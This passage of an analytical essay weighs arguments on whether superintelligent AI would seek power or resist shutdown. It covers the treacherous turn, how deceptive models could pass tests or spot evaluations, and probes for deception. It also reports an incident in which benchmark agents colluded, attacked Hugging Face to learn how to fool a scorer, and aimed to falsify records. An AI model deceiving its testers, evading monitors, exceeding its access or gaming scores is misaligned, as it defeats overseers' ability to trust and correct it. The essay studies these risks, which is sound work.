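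The two-in-three result depends on drawing all the values from one distribution. Suppose training has made shutdown fairly attractive, so the value of Off is still drawn from between 0 and 1, but the values of Red and Green are drawn from between 0 and 0.5. Half the time, Off is worth more than 0.5 and beats both. The other half of the time, all three values lie below 0.5 and are equally likely to be highest, so Off wins a third of those cases. Off is therefore best with a probability of 1/2 + 1/6, or two in three, which reverses the original result even though the agent has the same switch and the same two states to keep open.

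| How the states get their values | Pressing the switch is best | Leaving it alone is best |
|---|---|---|
| All three independently from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Off from 0 to 1, Red and Green from 0 to 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| As in the top row, but Red and Green always share one value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This doesn't refute the theorem. Any of the three states could get the wide range of values, and leaving the switch alone is usually best in two of those cases, when the range goes to Red or to Green. The theorem counts these reassignments correctly, but a forecaster cannot use it to determine which one training will produce.

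Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that an agent acts on the values it has, so other values it might have had are alarming only if it could easily have ended up with them. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most reassignments of his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before.

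The bottom row of the table shows another weakness. The result depends on what the modeller counts as a separate state. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 98 states and the rest of the world has two, the same counting argument that implied agents would avoid shutdown now implies that they would go to Dreamland in 98 cases out of 100. Either engineers could make most superintelligences safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that its 98 states are much the same and value them alike. The second answer is surely better, but if it is right, the number of states isn't much evidence about shutdown either.

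The counting argument was supposed to work without assumptions about what agents care about. One possible defense of it needs such an assumption, because it holds that the states an agent can reach by staying switched on differ in ways that matter, while one way of being switched off is much like another. This is plausible for most goals a human can think of.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would have desires and that nobody would have chosen them carefully, so they amount to a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks what decision theory can predict about such an agent, which he calls Sia.

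Each possible history of the world, or *world* for short, gets a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. Gallow draws these numbers at random, subject to three conditions. Nobody should expect one world to satisfy her better than another, her satisfaction with any world should be as likely to fall a given amount above the average as below it, and learning how much she likes one world should reveal nothing about how much she likes the rest. Sia then chooses the act with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

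Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so a forecaster can't predict a choice between only two acts better than chance. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more acts to choose from or faces a series of choices.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility is the value of that world, which could be very high or very low. If an act has an even chance of leading to either of two worlds, its expected utility is the average of their values, which tends to be nearer the middle. (When the values follow a bell curve, the spread for the even gamble is about 71% of the spread for the certain act.) Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, so an act with a wider spread is chosen more often, though it also ranks last more often. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's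 illustrations, Sia's probabilities of choosing three acts that leave different amounts to chance are 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia also leans towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. She should take the first prize only if she wants it more than every later prize. If there are n later prizes and all the values come from the same distribution, she waits with probability n/(n + 1), for the same reason that the agent in the earlier example leaves the switch alone.

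The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires, which supports one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, and can first change her desires in a way that guarantees she will take prize A. If she changes them, she can reach only one world, in which she has new desires and prize A. If she keeps them, she can reach two, because she can still take either prize. Keeping them is therefore more likely to be best, again with a probability of two in three if the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution.

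Gallow does not find a general bias towards the other four, which are survival, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The preference for certainty that he does find may even count against cognitive improvement, because Sia cannot foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer. A bias towards having more choices also need not favour survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option and end the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up many possible later choices, so a Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

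He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either. Similarly, the chance that Sia exterminates humanity might be tiny even if she is somewhat more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

Critics object that Gallow's models contain nothing resembling gaining power. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, while another spends its first step on improving technology and then makes 999,999 much larger changes. Gallow is right that random desires favour each plan equally often. But the thesis is about whether the best of *all* plans usually begins with better technology, and it might do so in nearly every case. The switch example shows how both can be true. Red and Green each beat Off half the time, yet leaving the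 switch alone is best two times in three.

He replied that he had set out to prove results about all decisions, not about one model. In the case his critics described, he thought two of the biases he had identified would pull against each other, because more plans begin with the improvement but those plans also leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would win. This is a reasonable reply, but in giving it he concedes that his results don't settle the critics' case. They show that rationality and random desires alone do not imply convergence on most items on Bostrom's list, but they leave open whether it would occur in decisions like those a real system would face.

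### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, supplies some of what the critics found missing. He describes a position by the *lotteries* it makes available, each a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the agent's options in every direction, it will almost certainly do so, because whatever its goals, it can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

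This gives some support to the items that Gallow did not find. Under slightly idealised assumptions, an agent that survives can do nothing and get whatever would have happened had it died, so survival offers at least as many lotteries as death. Likewise, an agent that acquires free information can ignore it. The argument is less straightforward for money or energy, because Tarsney has to assume that more of them would help with any end.

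But most real choices involve giving something up, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives the agent more power. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two options. With ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets the agent raise any one outcome to a probability of 25%, which leaves the other nine at about 8% each.

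Suppose an agent can either rule out one of ten outcomes or make one of them more likely. An agent that considers nine outcomes perfect and one worthless should rule out the worthless one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than about 0.92. An agent that considers one outcome perfect and nine worthless should make the perfect one more likely, which gives it 0.25 rather than 0.11. Both agents want power, but to do different things. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which option an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose, even with a general measure of power.

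The prediction improves for agents that have a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The easy agent and the hard agent would both want this power, since it includes every more limited kind. Real agents will never quite have it, but Tarsney shows that coming very close would be nearly as attractive.

How much an agent would risk for power still depends on its goals. Suppose that taking control would give an agent its favourite outcome, worth 1, and that trying and failing would give it 0. If it expects 0.3 from leaving things as they are, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 30%, but if it expects 0.95, it should try only if that chance is above 95%. Tarsney accordingly makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without seeking power, or who would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. He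 also thinks we could infer relatively little from the thesis about AI agents in a world like the present one, where no individual can hope for anything near absolute power and those who pursue it run great risks.

One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have any topping just by asking. In his sense, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, each can gain power at least partly by taking it from the others. A forecaster who expects a superintelligence to disempower humanity has to assume that it and humans would want different things and would not defer to each other.

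Philosophers have used the same form of argument to reach much gentler conclusions. On a common reading that Sharadin describes, Immanuel Kant argued that people with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. A superintelligence among many rivals might have the same reason. But one with nearly absolute power would not need help, so the agents whose pursuit of power is easiest to predict also have the least instrumental reason to cooperate.

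### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin's own objection concerns what it means for getting resources to "promote" a goal. Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. On the natural reading, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely, which requires something to compare the action with. Doing nothing can't be that baseline, because it is sometimes the best way to achieve the goal. In Sharadin's example, a job applicant will get the post if he leaves the hiring committee alone and lose it if he does anything at all.

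The argument for dangerous convergence looks weaker once it is clear what acquiring extreme resources is being compared with. Almost any agent does better to acquire extreme resources than none, but few agents will ever face only those two options. The worrying claim is that almost any agent does better to acquire extreme resources than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks that is false. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would do better without the million.

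He illustrates the mistake with an imaginary man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. It would be misleading to describe this as Brett having a reason to eat people whatever his goals are. His neighbours should worry about the comparison only if people and poison are likely to be his only options.

Some philosophers hold that an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to one in which the goal is achieved, even if it does not make success more likely. Sharadin argues that this view would not support Bostrom's argument either, because a world in which the gum buyer has an extra dollar is no closer to one in which he has bought the gum.

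### Open-ended goals

The defenders' best reply is to concede that some items on Bostrom's list may not be convergent and that most possible goals may not call for extreme resources. The danger requires only a few useful means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, and a superintelligence with a goal it can never finish. The standard example is calculating the decimals of pi, since an agent with this goal could always use another computer to calculate more digits.

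Defenders can add that a system may have several goals, and that one open-ended goal might be enough. If a system has ten goals and each independently has a 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. These numbers are invented, and goals from the same training would hardly be independent. They can even dispute the gum example. An agent that wants to make its success as probable as possible will never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it could always use more resources to check.

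Sharadin gives two answers to the point about open-ended goals. The first is that nobody has shown that a large share of a superintelligence's possible goals would be open-ended. The second is that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. For example, he would be happy to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because the pursuit is difficult and failure can leave a person worse off than a more modest attempt would.

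The answer about pursuit is good for agents of roughly human ability but weaker for a superintelligence, because the more capable an agent is than those who might stop it, the less it has to fear from trying and failing. In Tarsney's terms, Sharadin's answer works in a world with many powerful rivals and works badly when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the case that frightens forecasters like Hubinger. The answer about how common open-ended goals are is harder to rebut, because no argument from rationality can settle that question.

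An open-ended goal need not lead a system to harm people if its other goals keep it in check. Many people would always like more money, but most of them don't rob banks. Thorstad therefore asks why anyone should expect a superintelligence to want something so strongly that the gains would outweigh any concern it had for human beings. He is criticising a story by Russell in which engineers ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs on them. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

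He takes this as a sign that systems which understand morality won't pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the consequences. But if the orthogonality thesis is correct, a system could understand human values as well as any person does without sharing them. GPT-4o's reply shows that it could recognise the plan as monstrous. Whether such replies are also evidence of the goals a much more capable system would have is an empirical question that reasoning about rational agents in general will not answer.

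Tarsney rightly notes that the exact probabilities hardly matter in one sense, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But nobody has derived that figure, or any other, from instrumental convergence. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it.

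The thesis does predict the direction of an incentive. An agent whose goals are unknown is more likely to gain than to lose by keeping its options open, and in many situations that means staying switched on and preserving its goals. The incentive is probably strongest in an agent that has open-ended goals and could take control with little risk. How strong it is compared with everything else the agent wants, and how often the agent would act on it, depend on a distribution of goals that the forecaster must get from another source. In the example with the switch, one change to that distribution turned two chances in three into one, although the agent was perfectly rational in both cases.

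## Whether the behaviour of present systems is evidence about future motives

Forecasters cannot derive the distribution of goals they need from reasoning about rational agents, so they look for it in existing AI systems. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even if a system and its successor both passed every safety test their makers could devise, the added confidence most people would have in the next system could be unfounded.

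### The treacherous turn

Suppose an AI has a goal that conflicts with its makers' goals, and it understands that they will retrain it or switch it off if they find out. While it is weak, its best strategy is to behave well. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has a reason to pretend and can pursue its own goal. Bostrom calls this change the *treacherous turn*. A friendly AI would also behave well while it was weak, so its makers can't tell from good behaviour which kind they have built.

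An AI could deceive in less obvious ways. It might underreport its progress and fail hard tests on purpose. It might even let its makers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. The makers could watch its internal workings, but Bostrom thought a clever enough AI would suspect this and adjust its thinking. He saw one chance for them to catch it, after the AI first thinks of deceiving anyone and before it hides the thought, but he expected that this period might be short.

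In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compared this argument with one that philosophers called *sceptical theists* use to defend belief in God. Their opponents argue that a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good required it. One of them, William Rowe, imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody near. He argued that its pain doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably serves none, and that this counts against God's existence. Sceptical theists reply that humans know only some of the possible goods and evils, and have no reason to think these are a representative sample. God may have reasons we can't grasp, so they say we cannot conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so.

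Bostrom's critics make a similar inference in the opposite direction when they propose to keep an AI in a sealed simulated world, test it repeatedly and release it only if it seems benevolent. Like the sceptical theists, Bostrom replies by appealing to a mind that knows more than we do and may have plans too long for us to follow.

Sceptical theism has a well-known problem. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Nearly everyone would call an ambulance at once, but a person who believes that any suffering may serve a hidden good seems to have no grounds for confidence that helping is right. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may create a similar problem for our dealings with AI. If an AI can hide its abilities, a dangerous one may already exist. In 2015 he gave Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that won a television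 quiz, as possible examples.

He draws two opposite conclusions from this and does not choose between them. The first is that an idea that makes us suspect Watson of plotting is absurd, so we should drop or revise it and go on testing systems cautiously as before. He compares the idea to David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves the sun will rise tomorrow, which is correct but which everyone sensibly ignores. The second is that Bostrom is not alarmed enough. If we must take such possibilities seriously, we should stop all AI research now and hope that no system has already turned against us. The benefits of AI would not justify continuing, because we could not know whether an AI that helped us in the short run was good for us in the long run.

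Danaher's underlying complaint is that the debate has no agreed *modal standards*, meaning standards for claiming that a superintelligence could or probably would do something. He suspects the current standard is absurdly low.

The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of his case. A treacherous AI would choose what its testers see, which gives them a reason for doubt that astronomers predicting the sunrise don't have. Similarly, a restaurant inspector who announces every visit in advance has a specific reason to distrust a clean kitchen, even if she trusts induction in general. But his demand for standards is fair, and testers can meet part of it. To take a treacherous turn, a system has to tell tests from real use, plan over long periods, behave consistently and hide its plan. Watson could do none of this, so its treachery was never more than a logical possibility. Researchers can measure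 at least some of these abilities in later systems.

### Fifty clean tests

Suppose testers have a 10% credence that a system is deceptive, and it then passes 50 independent tests. If a sound system passes each test with probability s and a deceptive one with probability d, Bayes' theorem gives

credence after 50 passes = (0.1 × d⁵⁰) / (0.1 × d⁵⁰ + 0.9 × s⁵⁰).

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive. A sound system would pass each test 99% of the time, failing occasionally through incompetence, and a deceptive one would pass 90% of the time. The sound system then has a 61% chance of passing all 50 tests, and the deceptive one has about a 0.5% chance. If the system passes them all, the testers should lower their estimate from 10% to about 0.1%. But if a deceptive system would also pass each test 99% of the time, a clean record is equally likely from either,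 and the estimate should stay at 10% whether the system passes 50 tests or 5,000.

Bostrom and the advocates of testing disagree about the likelihoods, above all about d. They could therefore agree on every test result and on how to reason from it.

The truth may lie between these cases, because some deceivers would be better at deceiving than others. Suppose the testers' 10% splits evenly between clumsy deceivers, which pass each test with a probability of 90%, and careful ones, which always pass. Fifty passes almost rule out a clumsy deceiver, and the total falls to about 5.3%. Nearly all of that is the chance of a careful deceiver, which has risen slightly from 5%, and more tests of the same sort cannot reduce it.

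The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If all 50 share a feature that reveals they are tests, a system that notices it can pass every one, and together they may provide little more evidence than a single test.

### Whether models know that they are being tested

A deceptive system can most easily pass tests at the same rate as a trustworthy one if it can detect when people are testing it. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness* and have found a good deal of it in present systems.

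In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 transcripts to measure how well nine leading models could tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports their best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acts as an agent. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures are uncertain because *EvalDetectBench* also reports that results depend on how researchers word the question and on which model wrote the transcripts.

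*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests in particular and often identify their precise purpose. Larger models also seem to be better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this improvement follows a power law. That study covered fairly small models by the standards of 2026, so extrapolating its curve to a superintelligence would be highly speculative.

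Testers cannot rely on a model to mention when it suspects a test. *EvalDetectBench* notes that models that do not reason in writing before answering mention a test less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. The rate of such mentions is therefore only a lower bound on how often models suspect a test.

To see how much recognition matters, suppose a deceptive system passes 99% of the tests it recognises and 90% of the others. As before, the testers start at 10% and a sound system passes 99% of all tests.

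| Share of tests the deceptive system recognises | Its pass rate | Credence in deception after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.1% |
| Half | 94.5% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 98.55% | 8.1% |
| All | 99% | 10% |

Good tests remain informative even if a deceptive model recognises half of them as tests, but they lose most of their value if it recognises nearly all of them. The published scores don't show which case applies to a given model, because they measure how well it ranks transcripts rather than what share of tests it recognises.

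A system's ability to recognise tests is not in itself evidence of deception, just as noticing speed cameras is not evidence that a driver speeds. A deceptive system also wouldn't need this ability if it behaved well everywhere until it was sure it could win. Years of good conduct in real use would then be as uninformative as the tests.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

If good behaviour is weak evidence about motives, a critic may ask whether anything could count against the theory that those motives are bad. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that nothing could. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they say at the start, their critics think their work will destroy the world.

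Barnett and colleagues are criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the book, AI systems trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than we are, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make some testable prediction about systems that precede superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligence itself.

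In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they take as signs of alien drives, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to cheat on coding tasks and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are rare and distinctly human. Grok, for example, named itself after a person. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehaviour as revealing, but they call good behaviour weak evidence because developers trained the models repeatedly until they behaved well. Barnett and colleagues compare this to doubting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be generous or he might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

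The cookie example works because we know how rare poisoners are. We have no such knowledge about superintelligent systems, so the example assumes the low starting probability of harm that Yudkowsky and Soares reject. A closer comparison would be a job applicant, who has a reason to be charming at the interview.

The rules of probability support part of the complaint. If a failed test raises the credence that a system is deceptive, a passed test must lower it at least slightly. Suppose a sound system passes with a probability of 99% and a deceptive one with 98%. One failure raises a credence of 10% to 18%, while one pass lowers it only to 9.9%. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat misbehaviour as important evidence and good behaviour as nearly worthless evidence, but not as entirely worthless. Fifty independent passes at these rates would lower the credence from 10% to about 6%.

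Barnett and colleagues think the theory would most naturally predict that present systems plot to kill everyone, and they note that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. S.K., who annotated their essay line by line on LessWrong, answers that no existing model could take over the world or live independently of humans, so an attempt would gain it nothing. This is a good reply, but if both theories predict that present systems make no such attempt, the absence of attempts is not evidence for either theory.

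S.K. disputes that the known quirks are all human, citing GPT-4o's persona that was obsessed with spirals. S.K. adds that even human motives would hardly be reassuring, given that ordinary Germans came to endorse Nazism. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader had reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter called alien preferences a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough. That may be true, but another reader pointed out that it is a different argument from the one in the book.

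Other readers there objected to the demand for evidence. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and when researchers produce it earlier in the laboratory, sceptics dismiss the result as a toy example. A logical argument can be a good reason for concern in the meantime. However, logic can't settle how training affects a system's preferences, which is the subject of one of the book's main premises.

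Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes credit him with foreseeing how present systems go wrong. A forum commenter replied with a much older example. In 1998 two researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not punish it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Researchers had known for years that systems exploit badly chosen rewards, and people with very different views of AI risk expected more of it. Seeing this behaviour in present systems therefore does little to confirm any one of those views.

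A broader defence is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, as Deep Blue's wins were easier to predict than its moves. A theory of doom might similarly be right about a superintelligence while predicting little about the chatbots that come before it.

People can predict unprecedented events, but they usually have some direct evidence. Those who expected Deep Blue to win had its past games to go on, and an astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike has never seen one end a civilisation but can point to where the asteroid is tonight. Yudkowsky and Soares have no past cases of superintelligence and few early signs of it, so they draw support from evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them with cravings, such as the one for ice cream, that don't serve that end. Barnett and colleagues reject the analogy. They argue that natural selection can alter only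 the genome, while *gradient descent*, the standard training procedure, adjusts every number in a network directly. One forum commenter answered that developers hardly use this control, since they only choose a simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, then see what results. The answer is persuasive on this narrow point, because an engineer who can adjust billions of numbers without knowing what they do doesn't have fine control over motives.

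Yudkowsky and Soares also say that evidence from weak systems will not carry over, because the first AI able to kill everyone will face a situation no earlier AI has faced. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that they don't explain why the break between earlier systems and that one should be so sharp. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems resemble Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world. Such systems could do real damage and still be defeated, and their makers would learn from it. A perfectly patient deceiver would behave well throughout this period, so gradual progress helps only if some systems with bad motives are impatient or clumsy.

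A version of Barnett and colleagues' criticism also applies to their own view. They say that companies make AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them. On this view, a year without accidents shows that the method works, and an accident is a problem for the next round of fixes, so only an irreparable disaster would clearly refute it. Kraus thinks it premature both for sceptics to declare victory and for Yudkowsky to tell a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If present behaviour favours neither side, it gives neither a reason to change its forecast, and a figure of 99.5% has to come almost entirely from theory.

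### What the Hugging Face attackers were after

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 offers a better test because investigators could read what the agents wrote to themselves as they acted. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

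OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. They soon worked out how the benchmark generated its flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

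The agents were mistaken about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators reported little sign of the agents using their access for ends of their own that were largely unrelated to the benchmark. Someone who believed in *alien drives* would have expected such behaviour. An agent that had coordinated much of the cheating sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and its own task, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. The agents did aim to falsify their records, but in every case the investigators saw, the reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The worst cases his team found were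 about as serious as an agent proposing malicious code with a misleading description.

The attack is also poor evidence of a treacherous turn in progress. The agents knew they were in a test and still misbehaved in a way that was likely to attract attention. An AI waiting for its chance would have done its task or failed at it quietly. Other agents may have been waiting and done the same.

If present models mainly *imitate humans*, we would expect them to behave much like a group of people cheating together. Much of the record fits. Agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found one another, divided up the work, and pressed others to keep their promises. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the shared project and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Yet over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the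 time joined in quickly, which seems high for people who know they are doing wrong. Also, a model that learned to write from human text would probably sound human whatever its motives.

*Fixation on the score* explains the most. It predicts that agents would cheat where honest success was impossible and show great curiosity about the scorer, and the investigators found both. It explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Some of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway and so had nothing to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate with other agents might be the cause, which Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate.

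These accounts are compatible. A model could get its manner and its loyalty to peers from human text, and its persistence from training that rewards success. The incident fairly well supports Barnett and colleagues on one point, since they had named exploitation of rewards as one of the more plausible future risks. They had also written that "you do get what you train for". The July agents' behaviour suggests that this may be true but not reassuring if developers reward a score when they want honest work.

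The incident counts somewhat against their confidence that problems can be fixed as they arise. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again. One failed repair doesn't refute the method, but it shows that a developer can notice a problem and still fail to fix it.

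The investigation's findings rest largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not reflect their actual motives. The agents schemed openly there and showed little interest in falsifying it, which suggests some candour. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, may have described the agents too charitably, and could conceivably have lied. The investigators could not question the main model in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended for release.

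### Evidence from inside the model

Since a deceptive system controls its behaviour, testers would like evidence outside its control. *Interpretability* researchers look for this evidence in the numbers that a network computes. A common tool is the *linear probe*, a simple formula they fit to those numbers to detect whether the network represents a particular feature.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary-use prompts in six models. In all six, a probe at the best layer achieved an AUROC above 0.7. The models' internal activations therefore contain information about the difference, whether or not their outputs mention it.

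If a deceptive system behaves perfectly but looks different inside, such a tool could provide evidence that the 50 passed tests in the earlier calculation did not. Suppose a probe for deception raised an alarm for 70% of deceptive systems and 10% of sound ones. If the initial credence that a system is deceptive were 10%, the absence of an alarm would lower it to 3.6%, and an alarm would raise it to 44%.

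These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a superintelligence. To measure how often a probe catches deceivers, researchers need systems that they know to be deceptive. They can train some on purpose, but a model that became deceptive without such training may differ internally from these. Repeating the same probe adds little, because it will probably make the same errors again. A probe that separates tests from ordinary use may also be responding to a difference in style. Even if it isn't, it shows only that a model can tell the two apart, not what the model's motives are. And if developers trained a model until the probe stopped flagging it, they might teach it to hide the signal, much as Bostrom feared.

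### What would count for and against each account

The table lists observations that would help to separate the rival accounts, along with the possibility that a system is waiting to turn.

| Account | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | Systems pursue the same strange end across unrelated tasks, even when it lowers their score | With ample chance to pursue ends of their own, capable systems keep to their tasks |
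| Imitation of humans | Misbehaviour changes when developers change the human text that a model learns from | Training on tasks produces conduct that no human character in the text would show |
| Fixation on the score | Cheating rises with the amount of reward training and stops when nothing depends on the score | Systems give up score for another end that nobody trained them to value |
| A patient deceiver | Conduct worsens when a system is convinced that nobody is watching and that it could win | Conduct stays the same when researchers suppress the internal signal of a test |

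Finding a system that stops behaving well when it believes it is unobserved would be strong evidence about that system. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence, because the result depends on how well the researchers deceived the system, and a model that recognises tests is hard to deceive.

The July investigation could not make some of the most useful observations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If the training records showed that rewards had taught the agents to cheat, that would favour fixation on the score over alien drives as an explanation. Whether the agents would have done something worse would matter more to a forecaster, because an agent that breaks into a company to improve its score but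 refuses to do anything that might injure people is very different from one that has no such limit. The July transcripts contain too little to tell which kind of agent these were.

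## Three ways to justify a probability without precedent

A forecaster who cannot find out what a superintelligence would want may still assign the danger a probability, as Hubinger did. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept such a probability: by counting past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think none of the three works for human extinction caused by AI.

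When they republished the essay in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor added that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They also clarified their objection, which is that policymakers who hear "10%" will assume that some tested method produced it. They see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They favour numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make them about AI.

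### Counting past cases

To estimate a driver's chance of an accident, an insurer looks up how often similar drivers have had one. Those drivers are the *reference class*, but every driver belongs to many such classes. A young woman who drives a van in Leeds can be grouped with young drivers, women drivers, van drivers or Leeds drivers. Each group has its own accident rate, and the insurer can't determine from the rates alone which one applies to her. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

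Calling the probability a credence doesn't remove the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that people who treat probability as degree of belief either face the same problem or avoid it only by leaving unclear why anyone should be guided by their probabilities. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real question is which facts ought to constrain a credence. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical methods can keep the problem small across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual. An insurer with a hundred thousand customers can mostly live with that limit, but a forecaster of human extinction has only one case to predict.

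Narayanan and Kapoor list the reference classes that forecasters have tried for AI: extinct animal species, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Rough arithmetic yields very different probabilities from these classes.

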